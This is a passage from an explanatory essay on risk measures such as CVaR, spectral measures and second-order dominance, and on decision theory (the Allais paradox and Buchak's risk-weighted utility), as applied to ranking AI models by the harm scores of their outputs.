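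Expected disutility satisfies this condition, because the third model adds the same amount to both sides of the comparison. CVaR violates it. At the 95% level, A has a CVaR of 10 and B has 20, but if each shares a service with a model that never does harm and handles half the requests, both services have a CVaR of 10. If A's harmful outputs scored 12 instead, A would look safer than B on its own (12 against 20) but more harmful in the service (12 against 10).

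Rank-weighted measures obey a weaker version of the axiom, which Wang and Ziegel call comonotonic independence. Here, mixing means averaging two harm scores on each outcome instead of dividing requests. If three harm scores rise and fall together, averaging the third into each of the other two cannot reverse their ranking. This condition, together with the requirement that the risk of a constant score equal that constant, is equivalent to comonotonic additivity plus translation invariance.

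The best-known evidence against full independence comes from a pair of choices that the French economist Maurice Allais devised in 1953. Collins, in *Anomalies in expected utility theory*, discusses a version in dollars:

- The first choice is between \$2,400 for certain and a gamble with a 33% chance of \$2,500, a 66% chance of \$2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing.
- The second choice is between a 34% chance of \$2,400 and a 33% chance of \$2,500.

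Many people take the certain \$2,400 in the first choice and the chance of \$2,500 in the second. No assignment of utilities can justify both decisions. In each choice, the two options share a 66% chance of the same payoff, which is \$2,400 in the first choice and nothing in the second. The choices are otherwise identical, so anyone who maximizes expected utility must choose the same way in both.

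Rhoda makes choices like these. Briggs gives another version of the problem with unnamed prizes, and the following table restates it using harm scores for four invented models. Each model faces the same three groups of requests.

| Model | 89% of requests | 10% of requests | 1% of requests | Mean | Entropic, $\theta = 0.05$ | Linear spectrum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50.00 | 50.00 |
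| G | 50 | 0 | 100 | 45.5 | 50.40 | 50.50 |
| H | 100 | 50 | 50 | 94.5 | 97.87 | 99.40 |
| J | 100 | 0 | 100 | 90 | 97.91 | 99.00 |

F and G differ in the same way as H and J. The mean rates G better than F and J better than H. The entropic measure, which is more risk-averse, rates F better than G and H better than J. Both measures treat the two pairs consistently. The linear spectrum does not, because it rates F better than G but J better than H.

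The reversal comes from the 1% of requests that score 100 under G and J. In model G, they are the worst outputs and get close to the maximum weight, which adds about 1.0 to the risk. In model J, another 89% of outputs are just as bad, so the extra 1% ranks low and adds only about 0.1. The 10% of requests that improve from 50 to 0 reduce the risk by 0.5 in both comparisons.

### The charge of irrationality and Buchak's reply

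Critics argue that someone who violates the axiom can end up worse off by her own standards. Suppose Rhoda has to choose between F and G for a single request. Before she chooses, someone offers to tell her whether the request belongs to the 89% group, and to lower the request's harm score by 0.2 points if she listens. If it does belong, F and G are equally harmful. If it does not, G has a 1 in 11 chance of scoring 100, and she rates G's risk at 17.4, well below F's 50. So she expects to choose G once she knows. Before she hears the answer, that plan has a risk of 50.3, while F without the information has a risk of 50. She therefore declines the offer and takes F, forgoing the 0.2-point reduction.

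But Rhoda could have accepted the offer and then chosen F anyway, which would have left her with a score of 49.8 whatever she learned. Briggs concludes that Rhoda passes up a plan that is better in every case.

Buchak's reply depends on how a person plans over time. A naive chooser follows her preferences of the moment, and Buchak agrees that a naive Rhoda would be irrational. A resolute chooser keeps to her plan, so a resolute Rhoda would accept the offer, choose F and lose nothing. A sophisticated chooser predicts what she will want later and treats it as fixed. Buchak argues that the better plan is not available to a sophisticated chooser, because she cannot make her later self's choice. Briggs objects that Rhoda can perform every step of the plan. Buchak answers by comparing Rhoda at the two moments to two people who each do the best they can, given what the other will do. They reach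 a result that is worse for both, but neither is irrational.

Buchak concedes that a defender of her theory cannot both accept sophisticated choice and hold that norms of rationality apply to a person over time. An evaluator can avoid this dilemma more easily than most people because she can be resolute, publishing her rule before the test and then following it.

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew raises another objection, which treats an option's value as an estimate of what it will turn out to be worth. Take two bets on the same coin, one paying 100 on heads and the other 100 on tails. Rhoda values each at 25, and each has an expected value of 50. However the coin lands, one bet is worth 100 and the other 0, so the squared errors add up to 6,250 for Rhoda's values and 5,000 for the expected values. Buchak replies that decision theory should rank options, not forecast how they will turn out,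 and that Rhoda cares more about accuracy when outcomes are bad. She admits that an option's value on her theory is then no longer an accurate estimate in the ordinary sense. The same is true of spectral measures of harm, so a developer who wants to predict the average harm score should use the mean, even if she ranks models by something else.

Pettigrew also tried to represent Rhoda as maximizing expected utility by letting an outcome's value depend on the option it belongs to. For harm scores, this means recording each of model B's scores of 100 as 199. Buchak objects that the recorded values no longer describe any preference Rhoda has, because adding a constant to every original utility can change the order of the recorded values.

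Briggs also raises a practical difficulty. Someone who maximizes expected utility can replace a group of possible outcomes with one number and then ignore the group. Rhoda cannot always do this, because a group's weight depends on how its outcomes rank among the others. Buchak replies that she can when the group's outcomes have consecutive ranks. An evaluator who uses a spectral measure can therefore summarize the worst tenth of outputs separately from the rest, but she usually cannot summarize medical and programming requests separately and then combine the results.

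The Allais choices may support risk-weighted expected utility less than they seem to. Thoma and Weisberg (2019), in *No escape from Allais*, argue that the theory applies only when outcomes include everything the person cares about, and that it then struggles to explain the usual choices. They reject two answers from Buchak (2017), in *Replies to Commentators*. A similar doubt applies to harm scores. A score of 50 stands for many possible injuries, so the harm from Model F, which always scores 50, may be less certain than it looks.

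### Where all cautious evaluators agree

Evaluators do not always have to settle this dispute before they can compare two models. Model $X$ second-order dominates model $Y$ if its CVaR is no higher at any level:

$$\operatorname{CVaR}_p(X) \le \operatorname{CVaR}_p(Y) \quad \text{for every } p.$$

An equivalent condition is that $\mathbb{E}[\max(X-t,0)]$, the average amount by which scores exceed a threshold $t$, is no higher for $X$ at any threshold. The first condition ensures that no spectral measure rates $X$ as riskier, because every spectral measure is a mixture of CVaRs. The second ensures the same for expected disutility when the disutility function rises ever more steeply. Such a function is a mixture of pieces that stay at 0 up to a threshold and then rise in a straight line, and the expected value of each piece is the average excess over its threshold.

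Model A dominates C, and C dominates B, so no risk-averse disutility function can reverse that order, just as no concave distortion function can.

Two risk-averse evaluators can reasonably disagree about models D and E, the pair scored from 1 to 10. D has the higher CVaR at 95% (6 against 5.5), but E has the higher CVaR at 97.5% (8 against 6), so neither dominates the other.

First-order dominance is stricter and requires a lower quantile at every level. Everyone who prefers less harm to more then agrees on the ranking, even people who are not risk averse, and the ranking holds under any change of scale that keeps the scores in order. Second-order dominance holds under a change of scale only if each point on the old scale adds at least as much to the new scale as the point before. For instance, if real harm grew as the square root of the score, the means would be 0.32 for A and 0.1 for B,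 and B would be the less harmful model.

### A dominance ranking of language models

Nitsure and colleagues (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2024) made early use of second-order dominance to rank language models, applying it to scores that measure quality instead of harm.

In the first test, twelve models followed about 5,000 instructions, and eight automatic metrics compared each answer with the expected one. The researchers replaced each metric's score with the share of all models' answers that scored no higher, then combined the eight shares by taking their geometric mean.

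Exact dominance is hard to establish from a finite sample, so the method measures how far each pair of models departs from it. For harm scores, this means adding up each model's worst 1% of scores, worst 2% and so on, and squaring the gap between the two models' running totals at each point. The violation ratio is the fraction of the summed squared gaps that comes from points where the supposedly safer model is worse. It is 0 if that model dominates and 1 if the other one does. Models are ranked by their average ratio against all the others, and a statistical test determines which differences are significant.

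| Model | Mean win rate | Second-order dominance, automatic metrics | Second-order dominance, ChatGPT's grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Assistant | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| ChatGLM | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Alpaca | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Vicuna | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| LLaMA 7B | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Koala | 5 | 6 | 8 |
| Dolly v2 | 9 | 7 | 7 |
| Moss 6B | 10 | 8 | 5 |
| MPT-7B Instruct | 11 | 9 | 9 |
| MPT-7B | 12 | 10 | 10 |
| StableLM | 8 | 11 | 12 |
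| Flan-T5 | 6 | 12 | 11 |

The mean win rate, a common leaderboard statistic, counts how often a model beats the others and ignores how badly it loses. Flan-T5 ranks sixth by this measure but last by second-order dominance, and Nitsure and colleagues cite this difference to warn against win rates. ChatGPT's grades of the same answers also put Flan-T5 near the bottom. But first-order dominance, which assumes no risk aversion, ranks it eleventh. The case against win rates is good, but the test offers little evidence that aversion to tail risk changes the ranking.

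The violation ratio also gives the tail less influence than its name suggests, because it compares running totals instead of averages. On raw scores, model E almost dominates model D, with a violation of only 5.5%, even though E's worst outputs score 8 and D's score 6. E's mean is lower by 0.025, and that difference persists in the running totals from the worst 5% of outputs to the full set.

In the second test, five models each wrote ten continuations per prompt for about 20,000 prompts, half of them toxic, from the collection by Gehman and colleagues. Perspective API scored the text on six measures, including insults and threats. Based on the continuations alone, MPT 30B ranked safest, followed by Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B, Falcon 40B and Llama 2 70B. First-order and second-order dominance gave the same ranking.

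When Nitsure and colleagues scored each continuation together with its prompt, Falcon ranked last on the toxic prompts and last on the non-toxic ones, but second on the two sets combined. Llama 2 70B ranked first on the toxic prompts and last on the combined set. True second-order dominance cannot reverse in this way, because the average excess over a threshold in the combined set is the average of the two groups' excesses. A ranking by average violation ratios can reverse, though an error in one of the tables is also possible. Nitsure and colleagues do not comment on the reversal.

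Their results also support a warning against adding a multiple of the standard deviation to the mean. On the measure of identity attacks in replies to non-toxic prompts, second-order dominance ranks MPT 30B above Llama 2 7B, but the standard-deviation rule reverses the order.

### Severe acts as evidence of a disposition

Another reason to give severe outputs extra weight, even without any aversion to risk, is that a severe act can reveal more than a mild one about the person or system behind it. John Skowronski and Donal Carlston developed this idea in 1989 to explain why people rely so heavily on extreme and negative behavior when forming an impression of someone. Baumeister, Bratslavsky and colleagues (2001) cite their work among repeated confirmations that bad information outweighs good in such impressions. *Attention and weight in person perception* reports an experiment in which 126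 undergraduates rated the likability of people they saw in photographs, and extreme or negative behavior had more influence on their ratings.

Suppose a model with a bad disposition, meaning a lasting tendency to do harm, is 100 times as likely to produce a severe output as a model with a good disposition, but only 1.2 times as likely to produce a mild one. By Bayes' rule, each severe output multiplies the odds that a model has a bad disposition by 100, and each mild output multiplies them by 1.2. Since $1.2^{25}$ is about 95, one severe output is about as strong evidence of a bad disposition as 25 mild ones.

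This comparison covers only the harmful outputs, but harmless ones are evidence too. If a good model produces a mild harm in 10% of its outputs and a bad one in 12%, then model A's 100 mild harms in 1,000 outputs are the number expected from a good model. The 900 harmless outputs outweigh the harmful ones as evidence, and all 1,000 together favor a good disposition by about 7 to 1.

One severe output can greatly change an evaluator's forecast even if she is not risk averse. Suppose she thinks there is a 1% chance that a model is bad and produces an output with a score of 100 once in 100 tries, and a 99% chance that it is good and does so once in 10,000. Her expected harm per output is 0.02. If she then draws one output and it scores 100, she now thinks there is about a 50% chance that the model is bad, and her expected harm per output rises to 0.51, about 25 times as high.

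If she now switches from the mean to CVaR at 95% because severe outputs are so revealing, she multiplies her estimate by another 20 for a reason she has already taken into account. To avoid counting it twice, she can use the severe output to revise her estimate of how often the model fails, then apply a risk measure to the revised distribution, with weights that reflect only how much she wants to avoid the worst outcomes.
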